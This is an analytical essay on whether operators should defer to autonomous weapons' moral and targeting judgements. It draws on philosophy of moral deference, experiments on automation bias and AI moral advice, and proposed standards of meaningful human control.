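An operator can accept a machine's assessment of a particular case. Suppose the software reports that an attack on a launcher would be proportionate, and he accepts the result without checking it. The machine has then weighed the harm against the advantage for him, though he may still have his own view of what should count as harm.

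People can also adopt the priorities built into a machine. Planning software might count a farmer's death but not the loss of the well his village drinks from, and staff who use it for a year may come to plan that way themselves. This would affect their later judgements, including those they make without the software.

Some targeting rules require the weapon to make a moral judgement each time it applies them. To follow the rule "Hold fire if the harm to civilians would be excessive", the weapon must settle how much harm is excessive. A commander who adopts this rule in advance therefore accepts many judgements she hasn't seen. Arkin's ethical governor mostly avoids this problem, because people fill in its table of acceptable harm beforehand.

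Moral deference means adopting someone else's moral verdict because they gave it, without judging the reasons oneself. An operator who approves a doubtful attack and expects the drone to block it if it is wrong does something slightly different, because the drone has given no verdict for him to adopt when he approves it. If the drone then attacks, this shows only that no rule stopped it, not that it judged the attack justified. So even a good defence of moral deference may not justify what the operator does.

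### The case for deferring

Arkin's argument for armed robots starts from how people behave in combat. A robot feels no fear or anger, and it wouldn't distort evidence to fit expectations, as someone on the Vincennes apparently did. In a 2006 U.S. Army Surgeon General survey of American troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* defends Arkin's standard that a weapon should do better than the average human soldier but need not be morally perfect.

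This is a good argument for letting a machine apply rules. Soldiers who abuse civilians usually know they are breaking a rule, and a machine without anger might well follow it. But following rules better doesn't make a machine better at deciding how many deaths would be justified to destroy a bridge. The average soldier in a firefight may also be the wrong comparison. A drone operator in another country isn't afraid of being shot either, so a weapon that replaces her judgement should have to do better than she does.

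In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He was writing mainly about governments, but his answer extends easily to machines. *The Service Conception*, an article on his theory, sets out its main condition, the "normal justification thesis". An authority meets this condition if people conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by trying to follow its directives than by not doing so. For example, a patient has reason to take a safe dose of a drug, and is more likely to do so by following the pharmacist than by guessing.

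The test compares a particular person with a particular authority on a particular matter. The same weapon could therefore pass when the person is a new operator identifying tanks in a desert, but fail when the person is an experienced analyst watching a market.

Raz also thinks that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own judgement instead of being one more consideration to weigh. There is a practical reason for this, though it can seem servile. Suppose an operator judges attacks correctly 80 per cent of the time and a machine does so 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the machine will be right about 69 per cent of the time, and if the operator always follows her own view in those cases, she gains nothing from the machine.

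*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh a machine's output with the rest of their evidence rather than let it replace their own judgement. That seems better when the operator knows something unusual. If she has just watched a child walk into the target building, and is right 99 per cent of the time in cases that clear, the machine's permission to attack has about an 8 per cent chance of being correct. The risk is that operators will think far too many cases are that clear.

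The philosopher David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If someone else is more likely to be right about a moral question, deferring to them reduces that risk, so it can be admirable and sometimes obligatory. Enoch gives the example that he has tended to think his country's wars justified at first and to change his mind later, while a friend saw the problem from the start. It would be odd for him to know this and still go with his first impression of the next war.

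### Knowing that the machine judges well

To use either argument, an operator needs a way to know that the machine is the better judge. Raz's own version of this requirement is that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani discusses in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

Testers can meet this requirement for target identification because they know which of their trucks are launchers, but they have no list of correct answers for proportionality. They could ask a panel of military lawyers to judge a thousand imaginary attacks, then count how often the machine's verdicts match the panel's. A score of 90 per cent would show that the machine is good at predicting the panel's judgements. An operator who accepted its verdicts would then be deferring to the lawyers, which may be sensible, since they had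 time to think and she has forty seconds. But if the panel was too ready to accept the deaths of farmers, the machine's verdicts would have the same fault, and testers couldn't tell this from its score.

A machine's moral priorities are even harder to test. Two groups of experts might disagree about whether a government should risk its own soldiers to protect foreign civilians. A machine whose choices matched one group's view would fail a test based on the other's, and no further testing could show which group was right.

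Raz adds that an authority is legitimate only on matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, a condition his critics can use. Most people would rather choose their own spouse and risk a mistake than let an expert choose well. Killing seems more like the pharmacist's dose, because the farmer's life matters far more than the operator's independence. The arguments against deference try to show that something besides the right answer still matters.

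### Why understanding matters

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that adults have strong reasons not to rely on other people for their moral beliefs, even when those people are right. She says they should aim for moral understanding, which she describes as the ability to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions from reasons. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's description of the virtuous person as "her own moral compass".

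An operator who knows only that the software forbids an attack on a barn lacks this understanding. If he understood that the barn is off limits because a family is sheltering in it, he could work out that the cellar next door would be off limits too if the family moved there. He might also realise that he should warn the next crew. So understanding is useful as well as virtuous, especially where nobody has written a rule.

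Hills's critics can grant all this and still say he should follow the software's instruction to hold fire. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to her, accepts that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, but denies that this makes it bad or that people would do better to ignore reliable testimony. Hills herself allows that there are probably situations in which people should defer.

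An adviser can also help people understand. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd distinguishes testimony that people defer to from cooperative testimony, which can give them moral understanding. If a weapon displays "blocked: family reported in barn, 14:20", the operator can check the report and follow the reasoning. But explanations may not be enough. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa objects that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience is important for moral understanding. An officer who has walked through a bombed street may grasp something about the harm that she couldn't have learned from a machine or a written explanation.

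Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, takes a position between Hills and Enoch. He thinks people should by default make up their own minds on moral questions, but that other reasons can override this default. He adds that continuing to hold a moral belief because someone said so is generally worse than forming it that way. Someone who accepts on a friend's word that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong has done nothing terrible, but something has gone wrong if that is still her only reason twenty years later. By contrast, she could rely on the same friend forever for facts about where the foxes live.

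Knutzen would allow people to defer at first only when the matter is urgent, because otherwise they can suspend judgement and think. This exception excuses an operator with forty seconds to decide much more readily than a commander, who may have months between missions to find out why the software treats some attacks as proportionate and to decide whether she agrees. The operator's urgency does not excuse the commander if she never does so.

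### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) doubt that any machine could make moral judgements at all. John Danaher summarises their argument in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify it.
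3. So a weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise they draw on philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that following any code of conduct mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. The commander's rule about clinics, for example, protects patients on most days, but one day a launcher 150 metres from an empty clinic may be about to fire on a crowded school. She could add an exception for that, but the exception would need its own exceptions. Other philosophers think that people can state moral principles but need judgement to apply them, which would cause a programmer much the same trouble.

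Danaher thinks the first premise is too hasty. Programmers can train a machine on many examples and let it find its own patterns, so they don't have to write the principles down. He also isn't certain of the second premise, and thinks that claims about what machines can never do tend to turn out false.

Machine learning weakens the argument, but it also changes what people are handing over. A commander can read a written rule, including its exceptions, and decide whether she agrees with it, but she can't do this with the patterns inside a neural network. A weapon that uses one might handle the clinic and the school better than her rule would, but she would be accepting its targeting decisions without having adopted any rule.

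Even if machines can't make moral judgements, it doesn't follow that people shouldn't use them. Danaher compares a soldier who has sound moral judgement with a weapon that has none. The soldier is slow and misreads the scene, and so picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while the weapon does so 5 per cent of the time. Using the weapon would mean fifteen fewer wrongful attacks in every hundred. Purves and his colleagues accept that weapons may make fewer mistakes of fact and timing, and they concede that the comparison has some force.

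### Killing for the right reasons

Their other objection would apply even to a weapon that always chose the right target. They argue that those who kill in war must act for the right reasons, and that a machine doesn't act for reasons the way people do. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who keeps every rule but doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies, and to a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain race. Both soldiers might shoot only lawful targets. Most people would still be uneasy about sending them to fight, and Purves and his colleagues think the same unease should extend to a machine.

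But the people who use the weapon have reasons, even though the weapon doesn't. An artillery shell doesn't act for reasons either, and nobody thinks this makes it wrong to use artillery. If a commander fires to protect a town, she seems to kill for the right reason whatever weapon she uses.

The comparison with artillery holds only to the extent that the commander has judged the targets the weapon strikes. A gunner fires at a place that somebody judged to be a lawful target a few minutes earlier. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon for six hours has judged a type of target and leaves the weapon to select the individual ones. If she limits it to a small area for ten minutes, its use is much closer to that of artillery.

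Purves and his colleagues consider a similar case, a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. They accept that their objection applies to this mine and not to an ordinary one, because only this mine selects its targets. They also think it could be morally better than an ordinary mine, which kills indiscriminately. In their view, acting without the right reasons always counts against a weapon, but saving enough lives can outweigh this. So they might have to accept a weapon that cut wrongful attacks from 20 per cent to 5.

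Another reply is that soldiers already leave moral judgements to others. A gunner often gets only coordinates and fires because an officer told him to. Philosophers disagree about how far this obedience should go, and *Fighting Unjust Wars* examines whether soldiers have a duty to obey even when the war is unjust. If a soldier may defer to an officer he has never met, it isn't obvious why he shouldn't defer to a well-tested machine.

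However, the law requires soldiers to refuse clearly criminal orders, so they are supposed to keep enough judgement to recognise them. An officer can also explain an order, and can change her mind if she hears that there is a child in the building. So the analogy with orders best supports using a weapon that applies rules from a commander who is still there to answer for them. It gives little support to a gunner who adopts a machine's view of which lives matter, because soldiers don't have to adopt even their officers' views on that.

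### The dignity of the person killed

Christof Heyns, who was the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine treats the people it kills as data and denies them any chance of mercy. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered the reasons for it. He compares the decision to kill to a trial, where a computer that convicted only guilty people would still deny them a hearing before someone who could understand their case.

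Most people who die in war get no such hearing. A soldier under shellfire can't surrender to a gun 30 kilometres away, and the gunner may never know he was there. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, ask whether such objections differ from objections to long-distance weapons that people guide. Human judgement can also be cruel. If a vengeful guard looks a prisoner in the eye and shoots him, a human being has decided the prisoner's fate, but that doesn't make his death more dignified.

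Skerker and his colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons are distinctively wrong because they break a kind of contract between soldiers. In this view, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth, and a commander can't pass that permission on to a machine. This would explain why artillery is acceptable and an autonomous weapon isn't. But many soldiers are conscripts who agreed to nothing, and the volunteers probably didn't have this condition in mind. Sparrow's *Robots and respect* also defends the intuition that there is something wrong with autonomous targeting, but admits that the case for allowing it, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics usually acknowledge.

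The contract doesn't cover civilians, who never gave anyone permission to attack them. If a weapon would kill five villagers where soldiers would kill ten, rejecting it on grounds of dignity means five more people die so that a human can make the decision. The villagers might reasonably say they would rather live. Heyns and Asaro could reply that respect shouldn't be weighed against the number of deaths, but they would be making that choice for people who hadn't agreed to it.

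The dignity argument also applies to weapons that need an operator's approval. If Asaro is right that a person must consider the reasons for each killing, an operator who approves an attack because they trust the drone to block it if it's wrong hasn't done so. The drone hasn't considered the reasons either, so no person has judged whether the farmer should be killed, even though a person approved the attack.

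### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral judgement is partly a skill that people develop by making real decisions and living with the results. If machines take over those decisions, people may lose the skill or never acquire it. She calls this moral deskilling, and the armed forces are one of her examples. A lieutenant who has always relied on a weapon to hold fire may later, as a general, have to write the weapon's rules without having practised restraint herself.

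The Patriot officers who trained against missiles for 12 years and got worse at tracking aircraft show that military skills can fade in this way. It is less certain that moral skills do, because nobody seems to have measured operators' moral judgement before and after years of working with such a weapon. Johnson (2025), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises*, warns that decision-support systems could undermine human moral agency through automation bias and over-reliance, but does not measure this effect.

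There is also a moral objection to preserving the skill by practising it in combat, because a lieutenant might kill a family that the weapon would have spared. She can practise on simulated attacks instead, making hundreds of decisions and hearing from people who disagree with her. Vallor thinks technology could improve moral skills as well as erode them. But simulation works only if somebody pays for the training time, and an army that buys autonomous weapons to spend less on personnel may not fund it.

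Deskilling makes the other problems worse, because people need moral judgement to notice when a machine's verdicts are wrong. A commander who judges some cases better than the machine today might not in ten years, and under Raz's test she should then defer to it more, partly because she had deferred to it before.

### What cadets did with moral advice

People may be open to moral influence from machines, whether or not philosophers think they should be. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested this with 62 American military cadets with an average age of 19. For three months, as part of a course, the cadets ran simulated operations with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats. The researchers randomly assigned a humanlike robot to 41 cadets and a person to the other 21.

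At the end, each cadet read about an imaginary war and chose one of five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from all the soldiers and no civilians dying (about 6 million deaths) to all the civilians and no soldiers dying (about 4 million deaths, the fewest of any option).

The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and a third time after it gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths.

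| | Robot assistant | Human assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 41 | 21 | 62 |
| Changed their choice after advice to minimise total deaths | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) | 30 (48%) |
| Of those, changed again after advice to minimise civilian deaths | 18 | 10 | 28 |

The robot and the human had about the same influence, but one group had only 21 cadets, so the true difference could easily be 20 percentage points in either direction. The statistics imply that at least one of the 30 moved away from the first recommendation.

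Tossell and colleagues report that 16 of the 30 returned to their original choice, and they describe the other 14 as having made a lasting change. At least 13 of those 14 must have finished more protective of civilians than they began, because only one cadet in the whole study finished more willing to sacrifice civilians. So if the change lasted, it came from the later advice or from having thought about the question three times, rather than from the advice to minimise total deaths.

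The experiment can't separate those explanations, because no group of cadets chose three times without advice and everyone got the recommendations in the same order. Most cadets had started out closer to protecting civilians, so the later advice may have swayed them or just given them an excuse to return to what they already believed.

It is also unclear how many of the 30 deferred, because the advice came with a reason, that fewer people would die, which a cadet could have weighed and found convincing. One wrote that the new choice had "the lowest number of total deaths". Another wrote, "I adjusted my answer to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death", using the assistant's name, which sounds much more like deference. Explicit statements of that kind never exceeded 8 per cent of the explanations, and several cadets with the robot said they didn't trust its morals. But people often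 find reasons for a choice after making it. A cadet who had become convinced that total deaths matter most had also learned no new facts before changing back.

Researchers can test for deference by giving people the same advice with and without reasons. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), people followed moral advice whether or not it came with an argument. The paper attributes this to people finding dilemmas burdensome and taking any advice that relieves them of the burden. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found instead that, across 18 dilemmas, unexplained AI advice had less effect than advice with reasons, which swayed people about as much as social pressure from other people did. So some people seem to defer to AI advice while others are persuaded by its reasons, and which is more common may depend on the dilemma.

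The finding that robots and humans influence people similarly is better established. In four studies of moral decisions, Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do*, found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisers. People who got contrary advice after deciding were especially likely to abandon a choice to sacrifice some people for the greater good. The cadets who shifted back towards protecting civilians fit that pattern.

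In all of these experiments, people received advice but had to make their own choice. The cadets had already made one before the assistant advised them, so the advice could change an existing judgement. But an operator who relies on a weapon's restraint may approve an attack without deciding whether it is right. Researchers could find out how often this happens by stopping operators just before they approve an attack and asking whether it would be wrong, and why.

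## What keeps an operator's trust in line with what the weapon can do?

An operator who approves an attack without deciding whether it is right relies on the weapon to hold fire if the attack is wrong. That trust is calibrated only if the operator knows roughly how often, and in what situations, the weapon fails to hold fire when it should. Operators can hardly find this out for themselves, because wrongful attacks are rare and often nobody confirms them. Designers and trainers have proposed several remedies, but researchers have tested them mostly on people taking a machine's advice.

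### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its drone fails to block fewer than 1 per cent of wrongful attacks. A drone that failed exactly 1 per cent of the time would still have a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through n such attacks without an error. A clean record is good evidence for the claim only if that chance is small, and statisticians commonly ask for less than 5 per cent:

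0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298

Supporting a claim that the drone's failure rate is below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 300 error-free test results. Supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. If the drone fails once during the tests, the 1 per cent claim needs about 470 results.

Only attacks that the weapon should have blocked count towards the total. An operator who wrongly approves 5 attacks in every 100 would have to approve 6,000 attacks to give the drone 300 that it should block. At ten attacks a day, that would take about 20 months. An operator who has seen the drone block 20 wrongful attacks out of 20 can rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

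The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose testers run 30 trials in each of ten villages, and anything that causes an error in a village causes it in every trial there. The 300 trials then provide only as much evidence as ten, and even if the drone makes no errors in them, it could still fail in a quarter of all villages.

Finally, somebody has to notice every error. If investigators discover one wrongful strike in five, 300 apparently clean results show only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent, and it would take about 1,500 such results to support the 1 per cent claim.

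In service, the operator may never learn whether the drone made the right choice. A burning truck can look much the same from the air whether it carried rockets or pipe, and if the drone holds fire, the truck drives away with its load. An operator who counts every unconfirmed result as a success will trust the drone more after each mission, even if it performs badly.

*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes an experiment with feedback that tells people whose trust is inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully. Experimenters can identify misplaced trust because they know the right answers. Over a contested town, the software could do this only if it could correctly determine whether a truck was a launcher, in which case it could display that answer to the operator instead.

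### Stating how reliable it is

The simplest remedy is to tell operators how well the weapon has performed. In the aircraft study, West Point cadets changed their answers more readily for an adviser described as extensively tested than for one described as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians, who changed their answers in 11.7 per cent of trials with the tested adviser and 11.4 per cent with the one still in testing.

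Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had heard, but their trust depended on how the adviser was described, not on how it performed. If a military exaggerated its testing, operators who believed it as readily would trust the system too much.

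Software can also show how likely each recommendation is to be right, so that people know when to check. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions in which software recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the students also saw each recommendation labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and learned in training that these labels meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance of being right.

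The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy. Students did use them, but when the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its right advice as well as more of its wrong advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

This may be partly because even advice with the lower label was right 60 per cent of the time, so a person with two options and nothing else to go on should still have followed it. The paper contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which gave pilots advice about ice on their aircraft. The software's low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting it was usually the right choice, and pilots who saw the confidence display followed bad advice less often. However, some rejected every low-confidence recommendation, including the correct ones.

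A weapon's confidence score would help an operator only if the score was lower when the weapon was more likely to be wrong. A drone that had never encountered a truck loaded with pipe might identify one as a launcher and give that identification a high score.

### Showing its reasons

If software shows how it reached its recommendation, a person may be able to spot a mistake. The students completed half their missions with a fuller display, which graphed how the software had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had included. If the software had left out the rain, the graph had no rain symbol.

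With this display, students accepted right advice more often, decided faster, and reported less work and more trust. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, though the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. They also got feedback after every mission, and about 50 of the 200 recommendations were wrong. A weapon operator would encounter far fewer errors and might never learn of them.

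The software's reliability seems to affect whether showing its reasons helps people catch its mistakes. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied reliability between blocks of missions and told participants how reliable the software was. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which discusses their results, showing reasons helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable software but not from the highly reliable software, perhaps because they no longer looked closely. A weapon that a military has approved for use should be in the highly reliable group.

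People can rely on software's reasons instead of checking its advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), participants could verify the advice with a calculator for a small penalty. They did this less when the software showed its reasons, but their decisions were no more accurate. The paper counts the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time, but in targeting it would be a benefit only if the skipped checks would have found no errors. Raising the financial stakes worked better, because people then checked more and rejected more wrong advice.

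Time pressure is a further problem. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a recommendation. They were less accurate with 12 seconds. Showing them the reasons for the recommendation improved accuracy but did not make up for the lost time.

Changing how people get the explanation may not help much either. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting operators choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed display did. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) found in *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* that the benefit of explanations also depends on how well people can control their attention. A tired crew may have little attention to spare, so explanations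 may help it less.

### Judging before the machine does

Another remedy is "cognitive forcing", which makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. This means they have to look at the evidence, and if the two judgements differ, they know that at least one of them is wrong.

People who judge before seeing the machine's answer can still defer to it. Holbrook's participants judged first, and most still changed their answers when a robot giving random advice disagreed. In the aircraft study, where people also judged first, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. (These figures are higher than the ones given earlier because they leave out trials in which the advice was right.) Neither experiment included a group that saw the machine's answer first, so we can't tell how much deference judging first prevented.

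A weapon's ability to hold fire needs a different version, because the weapon makes its last check after the operator has approved the attack. The software could show the operator the question "Would you approve this attack if the weapon could not hold fire?" and accept the approval only after a yes. The operator watching the flatbed truck would then have to face the doubt they were relying on the drone to resolve. After a few hundred approvals, however, they might click "yes" without thinking.

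### Experience and training

A little knowledge of AI may make people worse at judging when to trust it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, in the survey from which Kahn and colleagues later drew their civilians. They combined each person's AI knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score, and recorded how often people changed their answers after receiving advice.

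| Background in AI | Estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| At the peak of the curve | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a one-day course on AI could leave operators more inclined to defer than no course would.

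The fall at the top of the curve depends on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions on AI correctly, and about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. People who had done badly in the practice rounds provide better evidence of calibration. Among them, those with little background in AI used its advice accurately about 50 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. But nobody assigned people to learn about AI, so some other difference between them could explain this.

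Skill at the task may also protect people from being swayed by AI advice. Participants who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers about 18 per cent of the time after receiving advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got all five wrong.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. The difference remained after they adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex, so greater knowledge of AI probably doesn't fully explain it. But they didn't test the effect of the training, and people who choose West Point may already differ from other students when they arrive.

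More specific training would let operators see the machine fail. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. So operators may be badly prepared for a failure if the weapon always works in training.

Trainers have to decide how often to stage failures. If the drone fails to block 1 in 200 wrongful attacks, most trainees would see no failures in a realistic course. If trainers stage 1 failure in 10 instead, trainees may conclude that the drone is hardly worth using, much as some Australian cadets stopped trusting software labels after one error. It might be better to teach which situations cause failures, such as a load of pipe at dusk, and tell trainees that the course exaggerates how often they happen. The drone would also have to fail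 by attacking a truck that it should have spared, because trainees would learn nothing about its restraint from seeing it miss a target.

### Measuring whether it worked

To tell whether any of this calibrates trust, a military has to measure trust and compare it with the weapon's performance. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a U.S. Army programme that attempted the first step, measuring trust, with 114 soldiers at six events ranging from a table-top war game to live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots. Soldiers filled in questionnaires, sometimes both before and after training and missions, while cameras and microphones recorded how they used the machines.

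In one live exercise, researchers put 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones had different levels of success, a design that could show whether trust followed performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and the paper does not report how trust differed between the groups. The drones dropped training rounds on static targets, so the exercise did not test whether soldiers would trust a drone to hold fire.

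The questionnaire also needs work. It asked, among other things, whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy". The answers didn't group together as Mezzacappa and colleagues expected, and they concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College reports surveying nearly 100 officers at the Army and Navy war colleges about imaginary weapons in October 2023. Each officer read nine scenarios with different AI technologies and rated their trust on a five-point scale. They trusted the technology more when it was not lethal, had human supervision and rarely misidentified targets. They also preferred technology that limited civilian deaths, protected their own forces, contributed to the mission and complied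 with international law. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent precision from any strike system without a human to hold accountable.

A month later, Lushenko surveyed nearly 500 trainee officers. They were more trusting than the senior officers, and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed a lot to the mission. The senior officers were not a representative sample, so the difference between the groups may not hold across the armed forces.

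The officers' trust changed with the description of the technology, which is all Lushenko's article means when it describes their trust as depending on "tightly calibrated" considerations. The weapons were imaginary, so they had no performance for trust to match. According to the headline of another article, Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, officers can approve technologies they don't trust, and this is a serious problem. If so, correcting an officer's trust in a weapon may not change whether the officer uses it.

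### Limiting the number of decisions

The more weapons one person handles, the less time they have for each decision. If every drone requests approval once every two minutes, an operator with four drones has 30 seconds for each request, and an operator with ten has 12. Tatasciore and Loft's results suggest that the second operator could be noticeably worse at judging the software's advice. This is indirect evidence for limiting the number of weapons per operator, since they varied the time and not the number of vehicles.

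A limit on the number of drones would not be enough if several made requests at once. A minimum time for each decision would deal with this better, because requests that nobody had time to consider would lapse. But if the operator can only veto attacks, those that nobody has time to consider go ahead, so the weapon would have to wait or break off. Giving operators too little work is also risky, as Hawley warned about the Patriot.

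### Humans as handlers

Wood proposes treating the operator as a "handler" who works with one system over time, as a soldier works with a combat dog. The handler doesn't know exactly why the dog acts as it does, but has seen enough of its behaviour to sense when it might go wrong. Wood thinks operators could come to know an opaque weapon in the same way, and that this familiarity matters more than an explanation of its software.

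The handler would join while engineers were still training the system, study its data, watch its mistakes and try to trick or "break" it. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and halt a strike if it put noncombatants at too much risk. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have some say in retraining. Wood argues that this also makes it clear who is responsible for what the weapon does, though a handler could still be blamed for a fault that no amount of familiarity would have revealed.

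Trying to make the weapon fail in training helps with the lack of feedback, because someone in training knows what the truck is carrying. A handler who staged 15 wrongful attacks a day could collect 300 results in 20 days while varying the villages, loads and lighting.

Wood accepts that the comparison with dogs has limits. A dog may make a mistake because it is frightened, and a weapon because of a programming error or data that an enemy has tampered with, so the warning signs will differ. A fault in networked software can also affect many weapons at once. And a software update could change the weapon overnight, leaving the handler familiar only with the old version.

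Handlers might also become too attached to their machines. Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software and moving it from one machine to another, so that a handler keeps the same partner when a drone is lost.

Familiarity can increase trust without improving prediction. Wood observes that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but he concedes that owners are not always as good at predicting what the animals will do. An operator in that position would be overtrusting the weapon. Wood doesn't test this idea, but researchers could do so by asking newcomers and handlers who have worked with one drone for months to predict which of 100 staged attacks it would block. If the handlers were more confident but no more accurate, their experience would have left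 their trust less in line with what the drone can do.

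## What should standards of human control require?

An operator who knows a drone's weaknesses still needs time to check for them. Suppose an operator approves forty attacks an hour, rejects none and has never seen an error. The operator has at most 90 seconds for each attack, but the drone is still formally under human control because a person approved every one.

The numbers alone don't show that anything is wrong. If one in twenty proposed attacks were unlawful, there would still be about a 13 per cent chance that an hour's forty proposals included none. But after an eight-hour shift with 320 approvals, luck no longer plausibly explains why the operator rejected nothing. Either the software is wrong much less often than that, or the operator is missing its mistakes. The operator's own experience doesn't help to decide which is true, because they may never have learned what was in the trucks.

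Philosophers, governments and the Red Cross have proposed standards of human control. This operator meets some of them but not others, and in some cases it is unclear whether the operator meets the standard.

### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" was a slogan in the treaty debate before anyone defined it carefully. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on when people control their own actions. Roughly, a person controls an action if it comes from their own way of deciding, and that way of deciding would have responded to a good reason to act differently. For example, a driver who would have braked for a child controls the car even if no child appears.

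Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for a machine:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** its actions trace back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who can understand what it does and why others may hold them responsible for it.

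Tracking depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If one of the forty targets had been an ambulance, would the operator or the weapon have stopped the attack? If neither would have, the system fails the condition even if all forty attacks were lawful. An hour of routine approvals can't answer this, but a supervisor could find out how the operator would respond by slipping in a few proposals that the operator ought to reject. An operator who catches half of all bad proposals has only a 3 per cent chance of approving five in a row. (The weapon would have to be unable to fire on the fakes.)

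The operator probably fails the tracing condition, because someone who has never seen the weapon make a mistake is unlikely to know where it makes them. But the condition requires only one suitable person, and an engineer in another country who knows that the drone can't recognise a load of pipe might satisfy it. That seems too easy, because the engineer can't stop the attack and the operator, who can, doesn't know about the fault. The condition would do more good if it required that this knowledge reach someone who could act on it in time.

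### Appropriate levels of judgement

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It avoids the word "control". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level differs between weapons and situations. According to the Congressional Research Service, people can exercise this judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the standard does not require them to control it manually.

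*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites the directive's 2023 version as the source of the most common definition of an autonomous weapon.

The operator who approves forty attacks an hour appears to satisfy this standard. The standard covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so it applies to the drone even though the operator must approve each attack. But it mainly governs design, and nobody has to show that the operator actually used judgement. The drone's design allows judgement because it includes a screen, a reject button and a pause of up to 90 seconds.

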